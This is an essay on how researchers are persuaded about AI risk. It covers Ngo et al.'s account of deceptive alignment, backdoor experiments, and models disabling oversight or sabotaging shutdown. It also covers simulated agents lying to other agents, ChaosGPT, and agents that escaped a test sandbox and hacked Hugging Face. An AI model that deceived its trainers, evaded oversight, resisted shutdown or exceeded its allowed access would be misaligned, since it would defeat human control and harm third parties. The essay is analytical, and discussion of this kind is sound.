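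Russell has described the danger this way since at least 2014, when he replied to Lanier that the main concern was not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. In *Human Compatible* he supported this with a thought experiment. Suppose you study a program's code and work out that if you run it, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. Learning that running it will also make the machine conscious wouldn't change your prediction, because you got it from the code. A chess program likewise beats people whether or not it experiences the game. Hawking, whose warnings Lanier had been reacting to, adopted the same framing in 2015, when he wrote that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence".

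The thought experiment assumes that you already know what the program will do, which nobody knows about a future AI system. If long-range planning turned out to require consciousness, for example, whether engineers can build conscious machines would matter a great deal. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025) allows for this possibility, and for the opposite one, in which consciousness helps with alignment and so lowers the risk, but treats both as incidental. That seems fair, because machines have learned to play chess, write software and break into computers without philosophers agreeing about consciousness.

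### A version written for machine learning researchers

Russell's examples mostly involve a designer who writes down an objective and a machine that maximizes it. Engineers don't build language models quite like that, so a researcher could accept his reasoning but doubt that it applied to their own work. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) for such researchers. They complained that most earlier writing relied on abstract concepts from classical AI, and that what had been written about deep learning, the training of large neural networks, hardly engaged with its research literature. They asked what might go wrong if a company trained a human-level system roughly as OpenAI trained GPT-4, first on a huge body of data and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human ratings.

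These arguments start with reward. People can only rate what they see. In one experiment, OpenAI used human ratings to train a program to grab a ball with a claw, and the program learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab.

Situational awareness is skill at using knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing what to do. The name may suggest consciousness, so Ngo and colleagues state that researchers can test for this skill by observing behaviour and should not confuse it with awareness in the philosophical sense. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of technical questions about systems like itself. A system with much more of this knowledge could behave well where raters would notice cheating and cheat where they wouldn't. As a precedent, Ngo and colleagues cite digital organisms, small self-copying programs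 that are nothing like a scheming mind, which once evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour while researchers were evaluating them and resume it afterwards.

Another example involves generalization, which is how a trained system behaves in situations unlike its training. In a toy game, a program earned reward for opening boxes, and each box needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting another key always helped. When researchers tested the program with more keys than boxes, it was as competent as before but pursued the wrong goal, collecting keys it had no use for.

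Ngo and colleagues say that a system plans toward an internally-represented goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. They expect training to produce the goals that correlate most reliably with reward. With the annotators Bengio described, that goal might be to convince people rather than to tell them the truth. Their account also gives a more technical answer to the sceptic who thinks a very intelligent machine would see what its makers meant and adopt that as its goal, because the training procedure selects the goal, and it selects for high reward and simplicity.

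The last step is to explain why such a goal might survive training. Suppose a system has come to value action A, but its trainers reward only action B. Training lasts 100 steps, and then people use the system for 1,000 steps without changing it. If the system takes A from the start, it may do so only about five times before training makes it prefer B. If it takes B for all 100 steps, training has little to correct, and the system can take A 1,000 times afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead would therefore take A and be corrected, while one that plans over the whole period would take B until training ends and appear perfectly trained. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. The planning system makes the same kind of calculation as the coffee robot and bears its trainers no ill will.

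Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to behave well during training and badly once the date had changed. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that it would arise by itself. Ngo and colleagues also decline to say how far existing networks have internally represented goals, arguing only that networks will have more of them over time, and they admit that many of their concepts remain informal. A sceptical researcher can reject the argument at either point, but the objection is then about a particular step in training rather than robots in films. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper in 2024, so at least its reviewers thought the argument belonged there.

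### Rewriting "the AI wants to survive"

The sentence "the AI wants to survive" invites the reply that a program has no instincts. In training terms, it might become:

> During training, the system usually got more reward when it kept running until it finished a task, so training strengthened whatever behaviour prevented interruptions. The system may behave the same way when a person tries to stop it.

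With this version, a researcher can check whether the training tasks included interruptions that the system could avoid, and whether interrupted runs earned less reward. If so, engineers could try giving interrupted runs full reward and test whether the behaviour goes away. Anyone who thinks the explanation is wrong can also point to the sentence they reject.

But the new version is longer, duller, and less definite about what happens next. It could describe a system that only has a habit, such as skipping a particular shutdown command it met in training, or one that predicts which events would leave its task unfinished and acts to prevent them. If someone pulls out the power cable instead of using the command, the system with the habit does nothing, while the system that plans may have already copied itself to another machine. The word "wants" suggests the system that plans, which is the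 dangerous one. To keep that meaning, the new version needs another sentence saying that the system chooses its actions by predicting which ones keep it running, which is nearly what "wants" means.

Some translations go too far the other way. In his *FAQ*, Bengio answers a sceptic who thinks that AI has no intentions by saying that most reinforcement learning systems already have intentions and goals, specified by a reward function. This makes the word "intentions" less mysterious, but the reward function describes what training favoured, and a researcher who assumes that the system pursues the same thing overlooks half the problem. The program with the keys was rewarded for opening boxes, but it pursued keys.

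### Goals, deception and scheming

Even careful writers slip back into ordinary language. The summary of the podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* put the "motivations" and "purposes" of AI systems in quotation marks, then used both words without them in the next sentence.

Some researchers think the habit does damage. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on "scheming" by AI with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Psychologists believed that chimpanzees were composing sentences. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace studied videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's famous 16-sign utterance was mostly a repeated demand for an orange.

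Summerfield and colleagues see a similar tendency to read human traits into AI, and ask researchers to avoid "unwarranted mentalistic language". In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. When the model then came across information that its developers wanted something else, it sometimes took actions such as disabling an oversight mechanism. The researchers called this scheming, which suggests that the model came up with the plot itself, although the researchers had supplied both the goal and the urgency. Summerfield and colleagues add that they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

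Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) made the complaint more precise in *Position*, a paper for another of the main machine learning conferences. Behaviour such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown has several possible explanations, they argued, and a genuine internal goal is just one of them. When other researchers re-examined one shutdown experiment, they traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and incentives to finish the task. Vague terms also make measurements unstable. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of model answers with different automatic judges and cutoffs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They accept the use of human-like terms when researchers show evidence that matches the claim.

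Lanier had a more political worry. Talk of people "helping the AI" reminded him of workers building pyramids for a god, when an elite actually got the benefit.

The usual defence of talking about a machine's goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said that we take the intentional stance toward something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer expects it to protect its queen because it "wants" to win, even if they are sure it feels nothing. Reading its code would be a hopeless way to guess its next move. On this view, goal talk is a shorthand, justified to the extent that its predictions come true.

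Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, show how the shorthand can work in an experiment. They built a simulated office in which AI agents divided up work on behalf of four employees. Two agents received private messages saying that their employees refused to work with a colleague called Bob because he had harassed them. Other agents then demanded reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 107 gave a false reason or presented a true but irrelevant one as the real one. Nobody had told them to deceive. Taraz and colleagues call this deception, which they define as systematically trying to make another agent believe something false, and they make no claim about intent. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged evidence against their statements but concluded that the statements weren't false.

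It is hard to find malice in the agents' behavior, since they were clumsily trying to protect someone from a harasser. The word "deception" is useful here because it lets a reader guess how an agent will respond to a follow-up question.

The shorthand works less well for language models than for chess computers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says it is often helpful, but that a model's "beliefs" depend far more on context than a person's or an animal's do. A model may play along with a situation just because it is described. The paper also warns against dropping such words entirely, because the worry about scheming concerns systems that have beliefs and act on them. A new kind of test may easily catch a system that deceives out of reflex, but a system that keeps track of what its overseers know may adapt. So a researcher who writes "the model deceived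 its users" is making a prediction, which may be wrong, about how the model will behave under the next test.

### Hinton's exception

Hinton's case suggests that persuading people doesn't require avoiding describing AI in human terms. He has said repeatedly that chatbots understand what they say, and has argued that some may already have subjective experiences. In his example, a chatbot has a camera and a robot arm, and someone secretly puts a prism in front of the lens, so the chatbot points to the wrong place. When told about the prism, it says that the object was straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it off to one side. Hinton thinks the chatbot would be using the words "subjective experience" exactly as people do.

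Yet other researchers take Hinton's warnings seriously. Bengio, who like Hinton is one of the field's most prominent converts to concern about AI risk, agrees with him about the danger but holds nearly the opposite view about machine consciousness. Bengio's *FAQ* refers readers to Hinton's account of how machines share what they learn. In *Science*, Bengio and his student Eric Elmoznino argued that believing AI to be conscious carries its own risks, including that it could get in the way of making capable systems safe. According to *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a commentary on the article, they recommend building AI to be more like a tool and less like a conscious agent, at least for now.

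Hinton's claim that chatbots understand is a claim about competence. The case for worry needs something like it, because chatbots that only string together plausible words are unlikely to outwit anybody. His claim about experience has no bearing on the risk and may put off some readers, since some researchers who wrote free-text answers in a reading test called AI consciousness a misconception.

There is one direct experiment on wording, though not with researchers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave American readers seven or eight pages about AI in one of two versions. One version said, for example, that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference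 to readers' views on losing control of AI, or to how they divided blame between users, developers and the AI itself, which bears on Lanier's worry.

A further 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Afterward they had a lower opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, and they described AI in more human-like terms in their own writing. The 815 readers in the study were members of the public, and the texts that varied in wording were neutral explanations, not arguments. A machine learning researcher who is tired of stories about evil robots might well react more strongly to an occasional "wants" in a description of AI. Hou and colleagues also note that small effects could build up over years of reading.

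The 2019 argument on Facebook better shows how the framing affects a hostile expert. Russell's coffee robot had no instincts, so LeCun's point about evolution no longer applied, and he turned to safeguards instead. The disagreement was then about engineering, which evidence could eventually settle, but LeCun and Bengio were no more worried than before.

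## From misuse by people to AI acting on its own

In 2019 LeCun asked Russell why anyone would build a machine with the wrong values. One possible answer is that someone might do it on purpose. A terrorist who uses AI to design a disease already wants to kill people, so the AI can do harm without an instinct for power or a flaw in its training. Researchers who find stories about rebellious machines silly can easily accept this, since people have turned most powerful technologies against each other.

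But this is a worry about people with a dangerous tool, and AI is only one such tool. Center for AI Safety's *Catastrophic Risks from AI #5* (2023) counts malicious use among the hazards that AI shares with other high-risk technologies, and says the only risk unique to AI is that systems may pursue goals against human interests. Some people who warn about AI therefore start with misuse and try to lead listeners to this less familiar risk. In their story, a person gives a capable system a harmful or open-ended goal, and the system then pursues it in ways that nobody can stop.

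Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023) gave the most systematic version of the argument by a machine learning researcher, setting it out as a chain of definitions, hypotheses and claims.

### Bengio's steps

- Definition 1: a potentially rogue AI is an autonomous system that could behave in ways that would be catastrophic for a large fraction of humans.
- Hypothesis 1: machines can have human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines.
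- Hypothesis 2: a computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because of the technological advantages of computers.
- Definition 2: an autonomous goal-directed entity sets its own goals, possibly as steps toward a goal that people gave it, and acts on them.
- Claim 1: if both hypotheses are true, people could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed.
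- Claim 2: such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
- Claim 3: people could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew how to build superintelligence.

Bengio thinks scientists broadly agree on Hypothesis 1. He says rejecting it would require believing in a supernatural ingredient of intelligence or denying that intelligence comes down to computation. Hypothesis 2 relies on the same facts about digital copies that Hinton uses, though Bengio grants that evolution gave brains some useful built-in tricks that AI lacks. He supports Claim 1 by noting that reinforcement learning already produces goal-directed systems.

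Claim 2 is nearly true by definition, as Bengio acknowledges. A system counts as potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it will avoid harm, and nobody can give that guarantee for any AI system today. A sceptic could therefore accept all three claims and conclude only that a dangerous machine is possible. Bengio raises this objection himself and mainly answers that some people would build one deliberately.

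Anger, hatred, cults and psychosis already lead people to violence. According to Bengio, the damage is limited because such people are somewhat rare and a single person usually lacks the means to cause a catastrophe. A public recipe for a rogue AI would provide those means. A nuclear bomb, by comparison, takes huge capital and expertise to build and destroys only one city or region. Bengio also didn't expect built-in restrictions to hold, because people had found ways around ChatGPT's within months.

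### Whose goal it is

If a machine tries to destroy humanity because its owner told it to, the owner's malice explains the attack, but the example doesn't show that AI would ever act against its user's wishes. Bengio's other examples come closer to showing this, because the person in them intends less of the harm.

| Instruction | What the system does | How much of the harm the person intended |
|---|---|---|
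| Destroy humanity | Looks for ways to do it | All of it |
| Destroy the enemy's computer networks | Treats the enemy's people as obstacles | Some of it |
| Fix climate change | Designs a virus that kills much of the population | None of it |

He gives several reasons why a system might exceed its instructions. It may understand them imperfectly, or set itself subgoals its owner never considered. Armies and companies may also give their systems more autonomy because that improves performance, so a cautious developer would lose ground to a careless one. In another scenario, which researchers call wireheading, a system discovers how to control its own reward and pursues that reward over anything people have asked for. The name comes from experiments in which an animal could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of its brain, and kept pressing instead of eating.

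The argument can stall because the first row of the table, which hardly anyone will dispute, is little evidence for the last. A language model trained on human conversation can tell that a request to fix the climate isn't a request for a plague. Doubting that it would act on that knowledge requires a separate reason, such as the coffee calculation or the program that learned to collect keys. Talking about misuse makes a listener more willing to imagine an AI catastrophe, but the older arguments are still needed to show that a machine could cause one against its owner's wishes.

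### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

Bengio thought the safest AI would have no goals and would only answer questions. But as he pointed out in his *FAQ*, somebody could write a wrapper, a fairly simple program that asks the harmless system how to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, and then asks what to do next.

Auto-GPT, which appeared at the end of March 2023, was a wrapper of this kind around OpenAI's language models. The user typed some goals in ordinary English. The program asked the model for a plan, took a step such as searching the web or saving a file, sent the model the result, and asked for the next step. It often got stuck repeating itself.

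Within weeks of Auto-GPT's release, someone used it to create ChaosGPT, whose goals included destroying humanity and gaining power over the world. ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and posted threats on Twitter. It did no harm, and the user could have stopped it by closing the program. Bengio described it as a joke "for now".

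ChaosGPT is a partial counterexample to LeCun's objection that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine a terrible objective. Someone gave an AI tool such an objective for fun, almost as soon as the tool existed. But ChaosGPT didn't escape anyone's control, and it was far too weak to show whether a stronger system would. It illustrates only the first row of the table.

Auto-GPT is arguably more important. Even if a company builds a perfectly safe question-answering system, the danger depends on what other people attach to it. A reader commenting on *Yoshua Bengio*, a forum post that shared the essay, wrote that this point was rarely discussed and needed someone to promote it. The reader also thought the essay could introduce newcomers to the subject, partly because an AI researcher wrote it rather than someone who works on AI safety.

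### The probability formula

In June 2023 Bengio turned the argument into a small calculation in his *FAQ*. He asked readers to estimate the probability of four statements, all of which assume that governments make no relevant changes to regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something whose success would be catastrophic.
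- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: even if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader picks PA = 0.5, PB = 0.4, PC = 0.5 and PD = 0.8. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the chance of at least one is 0.7. The risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07, or 7%.

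The formula has separate terms for misuse and autonomy. A reader who thinks machines will never become misaligned can set PC to 0 and still get 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4%.

Bengio also remarks that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by nearly the same factor. This is true if everyone with access is equally likely to cause trouble. In the example, PB would fall to about 0.0005 and PC to about 0.0007, making the risk about 580 times lower. But those who keep access would include the companies and armies building the most powerful systems. If they are the ones likely to create a misaligned AI, PC stays at 0.5.

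| Case | PB | PC | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Machines never become misaligned | 0.4 | 0 | 4% |
| Access cut 1,000 times, everyone equally dangerous | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.012% |
| Access cut 1,000 times, developers likely to lose control | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 5% |

So whether limiting access would nearly solve the problem or hardly help depends on who is most likely to cause it.

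The formula treats B and C as independent, although the same reckless person might bring about both. It also uses the same value of PD for both an attack by a person and a machine out of control, though one may be harder to defend against than the other.

Statement D also mentions only existing defences, but defenders should have very capable AI too by the time superhuman AI arrives. Bengio replies that people would need safe AI before they could rely on it for protection. He worries most about an algorithmic improvement that puts one system far ahead of all others, so that its handlers have "something like dynamite in their hands". People who expect a slow takeoff would think this unlikely and might choose a higher PD.

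### One problem or two

Many people who hear "catastrophe caused by AI" think of someone causing it on purpose, even when the speaker means something else. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine learning researcher Krueger (2023) criticized the habit of classifying every danger as one or the other. In the comments, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended the distinction, writing that newcomers strongly assume he is talking about people who want a catastrophe, "even after the first 25 times" he insists that he isn't. Another forum post, *Proposal*, advises people to answer the question "do you mean misuse?" with "no, accident". Interviewers have also found academics more worried about intentional harm than about machines acting on their own.

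Someone who considers only misuse by people will probably conclude that the solution is to control access. Companies could check who their customers are, refuse dangerous requests, and keep the strongest models off the internet. None of these measures helps with a model that misbehaves for an honest customer or inside the company that built it.

Krueger thought that "accident" was no better. He thought the word suggested a surprise, but he was worried about foreseeable harm that people risk anyway because of competition. As he put it, "a known side-effect is not an accident". He warned that if speakers leave out the competition, listeners will think of either science fiction or ordinary software reliability. Bengio's essay does include competition, describing armies and companies that grant their systems more autonomy.

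Rob Bensinger, another commenter, suggested a way to classify the mixed cases. He would call it an accident if someone tried to become a dictator with an AI that turned out not to follow orders, because what that person wanted would no longer matter.

Ngo, whose paper for machine learning researchers set out the danger in training terms, wanted to drop the distinction altogether. As AI systems become agents, Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, argued, misusing one will mean telling it to go off and do something by itself. From then on, misuse and misalignment will look much the same. He also thought that the technical remedies overlap:

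| Against misaligned AI | Against misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI does | Monitor what users do with the AI |
| Find out whether a model that seems well behaved will suddenly change | Find out whether somebody has planted a hidden trigger in a model |
| Stop one AI from sending another a message that makes it do harm | Stop a person from doing the same with a cleverly worded request |

Ngo added that remedies can differ more within misuse than between misuse and misalignment. Publishing a model's weights is a bad idea if the danger is terrorists making biological weapons, but it might help everyone else build defences if the danger is governments, which would have strong AI anyway. He proposed treating any group of people and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately as a "misaligned coalition", whoever is in charge of it. He had no clear classification of these coalitions, but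 he wanted one frame to cover both small and large ones.

Ngo is persuasive about monitoring and testing, but some important measures address only misuse or only misalignment. Banning a malicious customer, for example, does nothing to correct a misaligned model. The distinction also matters when somebody has to stop an attack, because the owner of a runaway system, unlike a criminal, wants to help.

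### The 2026 report and the Hugging Face break-in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts with Bengio as chair, separates misuse by people from AI acting on its own. Its chapter on risks divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report adds that its categories can overlap.

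Bengio's example of a malicious person is also part of the discussion of loss of control. The writers say loss of control requires three things: an AI system with enough capability, a tendency to use that capability against human control, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Someone could deliberately give a system that tendency out of malice, because they believe humans should have less control over AI, or because they are emotionally attached to a chatbot. But the writers call misalignment the more common concern, and they don't know how many people would want to undermine control or whether those people could.

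They also said that criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI, whereas the evidence for loss of control came mostly from laboratory experiments. In their February 2026 report, which covers research published before December 2025, they wrote that current systems could not cause loss of control because agents lost track of long tasks and usually failed or got caught when trying to evade oversight.

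The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 resembles Bengio's story in some ways. According to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report based on a BBC interview, OpenAI's agents used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their hacking test, and broke in with stolen credentials and other flaws. Hugging Face recorded 17,000 attacks in a very short time and at first did not know who was behind them.

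The journalist Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, made much the same point as LeCun, that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents, and added that the agents took a logical route to an outside server. He thought observers had accepted the industry's account of its own products too readily. These are good reasons to reject talk of a rebellion, but they are weaker as a reply to Bengio, whose argument starts with a person giving an instruction. OpenAI asked the agents to solve a test, and nobody asked them to attack another company.

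The incident still falls well short of loss of control as the February report defines it, because Hugging Face limited the breach. It makes the middle row of the table easier to believe than it was in 2023, because the people involved wanted the system to do some hacking and it did much more than they wanted. It is weaker evidence of whether a system would do the same during ordinary work with its usual safeguards on.

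Access controls would not have prevented the attack, because the company that made the models was testing them in-house. An expert similarly said in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* that what happens inside the leading AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside. Misuse filters also hindered the investigation. Playtech's *Agenții OpenAI au atacat Hugging Face, dar nu s-au răzvrătit* reported that commercial models with their filters on refused to help Hugging Face, so its staff turned to a Chinese model they could run on their own machines.

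Less dramatic cases may be easier to miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes loss of control as a gradual erosion of human oversight and notes that people often dismiss warning signs in commercial products as "glitches".

Most recorded harm still comes from people. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, misuse and crime are among the risks already most visible in actual incidents. Even the Hugging Face attack has turned some people's attention back to human attackers. Thomas Wolf, the company's co-founder, called it a wake-up call and expected such attacks to become one of the most common kinds of cyberattack. Playtech warned that real attackers could use open models in the same way.

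## What converts say changed their minds

Bengio had known the basic argument about AI risk for nearly four years when he explained, in May 2023, how a rogue AI could arise. He later said why the argument had made so little difference to him at first, and Hinton and several other researchers have described how their own views developed. These accounts are the most direct evidence of what changed researchers' minds, though people can be mistaken about their own reasons.

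### Bengio

Bengio writes that for most of his career, which began in 1986, he didn't think about whether his research might do harm, because its results seemed so far from human abilities. He became more interested in AI's effects on society as companies started to use it. His discussions with social scientists led to the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI. From 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI. The dangers he had in mind were discrimination and autonomous weapons, which he thought regulation could deal with.

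So he already took some harms from AI seriously when he read Russell's book in draft. He accepted that a misaligned superhuman machine would be dangerous, but thought that this would matter only in a distant future. He held several beliefs that, he says, are still common in the field:

- Human-level AI was decades to centuries away.
- The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.
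- Society would get large benefits from AI well before anyone built something dangerous.
- Human-level AI would probably work differently from current methods, so it was hard to design safeguards for it in advance.

The last two depend heavily on the first. If human-level AI was close, there might be no long period of benefits before it arrived, and the machine that needed safeguards might be developed from those already in the laboratory.

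He first looked for ChatGPT's failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed, because the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected. He told TIME that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral" and that he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust.

Yoshua Bengio had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredient for "system 2" reasoning, the slow, deliberate kind that psychologists distinguish from quick intuition. GPT-4 was visibly better at it than earlier models, although OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power, longer training, or more and better data. Bengio had also been working for over two years on a new training method that might close the remaining gap. Together, these made it unlikely that human-level AI was a century away, and he cut his estimate to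 between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. At 59, he might well live to see it.

Bengio changed his mind partly because he was confident in his own unfinished research, so it would be hard to change another researcher's mind the same way with an essay.

Bengio then gives Hinton's hardware argument as a reason to expect that human-level machines would quickly become superhuman, and credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May. But Bengio had already gone public in March, when he signed the letter asking for caution about systems stronger than GPT-4, so the talk cannot explain his signature. He probably already knew the facts about digital hardware, as most people in his field do, and got from Hinton a clear way of putting them together. He also told TIME that he and Hinton had come to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other".

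His remaining reasons concern what people could do with the models. He realized they had absorbed a great deal about people and society that somebody could exploit. A malicious user could turn a harmless model into a harmful one at almost no cost, with a cleverly written prompt or a little extra training. Auto-GPT then showed him how cheaply somebody could turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. He says he started reading more about AI safety only after this, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Russell had made much the same point in the book Bengio read in 2019.

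Bengio describes changing his mind as painful because he had to question the value of his life's work. He says people naturally look for reassuring arguments instead. Thinking about his 20-month-old grandchild made the danger harder to dismiss. These feelings may explain why he took so long to act on the argument after accepting it, though they are not arguments about AI.

Yoshua Bengio told TIME in August 2023 that he planned to start moving his work toward technical safety research. He later chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and in 2025 founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs. He changed his work, the most demanding outcome on the scale at the start of this report, about four years after accepting the argument.

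Hearing the argument and then seeing the new systems does not fully explain why Bengio changed his mind. LeCun took part in the same 2019 debate with Russell, saw the same systems in 2023, and stayed unmoved. Unlike Bengio, he continued to think that language models lacked something essential. The argument may still have prepared Bengio, since a researcher who had never thought about misaligned machines might have seen GPT-4 and felt only excitement.

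### Hinton

Before 2023, Hinton worried about how people would use AI. He hated the idea of autonomous weapons and feared that leaders such as Vladimir Putin would use AI to spread fake news. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he said he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat".

Asked what changed his mind, Geoffrey Hinton cited the ability of Google's language model PaLM to explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said. He concluded that this might be a much better form of intelligence than ours, and that if so, it would replace us. To explain an unfamiliar joke, a program has to work out what the listener expects and how the punchline upsets that expectation. Google published examples of PaLM doing this in April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared.

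Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* describes a second turning point, when Hinton saw how much better neural networks are than people at sharing what they learn. He told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Both observations undermined the same belief. Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had thought that brains were better and that neural networks were feeble attempts to imitate them. On that view, imitating the brain more closely should lead to better machines, with the brain as roughly the limit. In 2023 he began to suspect that neural networks already had a better way of learning than the brain.

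He supported this with a comparison. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he told a conference that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but know a thousand times as much as a person. He gave the brain 100 trillion connections. If a model has one trillion, it holds

1,000 × (100 trillion ÷ 1 trillion) = 100,000

times as much knowledge per connection. The figure is only as good as Hinton's guess of a thousand, and it leaves out what a brain stores about seeing, walking and other people's faces. It also measures what a model stores, not how much text the model needed to learn it.

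Hinton also shortened his timeline. He told Lazarus that machines might become smarter than people in 20 years or in five. Fortune (2023) quoted him telling MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether this would happen.

Hinton used instrumental subgoals to explain why a smarter machine might be dangerous. He gave Lazarus the example of a baby in a highchair who drops his spoon, watches his mother pick it up, and drops it again. Hinton said the baby is learning to control his mother, because control makes every other goal easier to achieve. He expected people to let AI systems set their own subgoals, since that makes the systems efficient, and he expected the systems to discover that getting more control is a useful subgoal. His reasoning is close to Omohundro's and Bostrom's.

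He also told Lazarus that if several very capable systems existed and one began copying itself, the one that copied itself best would displace the others, and being nice to people might not help it do that. This is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere that digital minds should be less warlike because they did not evolve, though he seems to have thought that they could still start to evolve.

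Hinton presented subgoals as the way AI could cause harm, but did not say they had changed his mind. He does not credit anyone's book or essay on AI risk in either the interview with Lazarus or Brown's report of the conference. Bengio started with the argument about control but lacked the short timeline, whereas Hinton says he was first shocked by what a machine could do and then explained why it might be dangerous.

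Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023. The three reasons he gave Lazarus don't suggest a sacrifice for his new beliefs. He was 75 and found the technical work harder. He wanted to praise Google's conduct from outside, where people would believe him. He had also noticed that people inside an organization censor themselves a little.

### Worried before ChatGPT

David Duvenaud, who works on deep learning at the University of Toronto, was already worried about AI risk nine months before ChatGPT was released. In February 2022, he spoke to Vael Gates, who was interviewing AI researchers about their views on risk (transcript in Gates 2022, *Interview with David Duvenaud*).

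His favourite analogy was a version of the gorilla problem. Primates produced something very slightly smarter than themselves and very slightly unaligned, he said, and now no monkey can give a speech that will change our minds. He guessed that within five or ten years expensive AI systems would do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well. He expected everything to change quickly five or ten years after that, though he thought it could well take a decade or two longer. He reached this timeline without the shock of a chatbot, and it was close to the one Bengio reached a year later.

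Gates removed the details of how Duvenaud first heard about AI safety, so the transcript doesn't show what originally worried him, but he did explain what kept him interested. He had read Christiano and found the arguments persuasive. He also called safety researchers a "surprisingly awesome group of people", admired their honesty with themselves, and said he saw none of the obvious dead ends that bright people in some other fields spend their lives on.

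He also said that the worth of AI safety can only be shown by argument, and that people should generally not trust themselves to evaluate arguments. This made him a little worried about the field becoming mainstream. He expected institutes for "AI safety" that would work on self-driving cars.

His worry had not changed his main work. He had spent perhaps 400 or 500 hours on safety research, but he chose his main subject largely because it was fun and didn't need a huge team. One of his safety projects was about systems that learn what people want by watching them. Such a system might infer that someone who crashed a car by accident had wanted to crash. After he had thought about this problem for a while, it seemed too obvious to publish, so he gave up halfway. Other people then published papers on it, which turned out to be useful, and he was "a little ashamed".

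Duvenaud later changed his work, at least for a time. Forethought's *Politics and Power Post-Automation* mentions an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's Alignment Science team and a paper he co-wrote, *Gradual Disempowerment*. By 2025 his main argument no longer required misaligned AI. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that people's control over their governments is already weak, and used North Korea as an example, as he had with Gates. He argued that people who were no longer needed as workers could lose their influence over the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. According to Wiblin's summary of the conversation, Duvenaud put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%.

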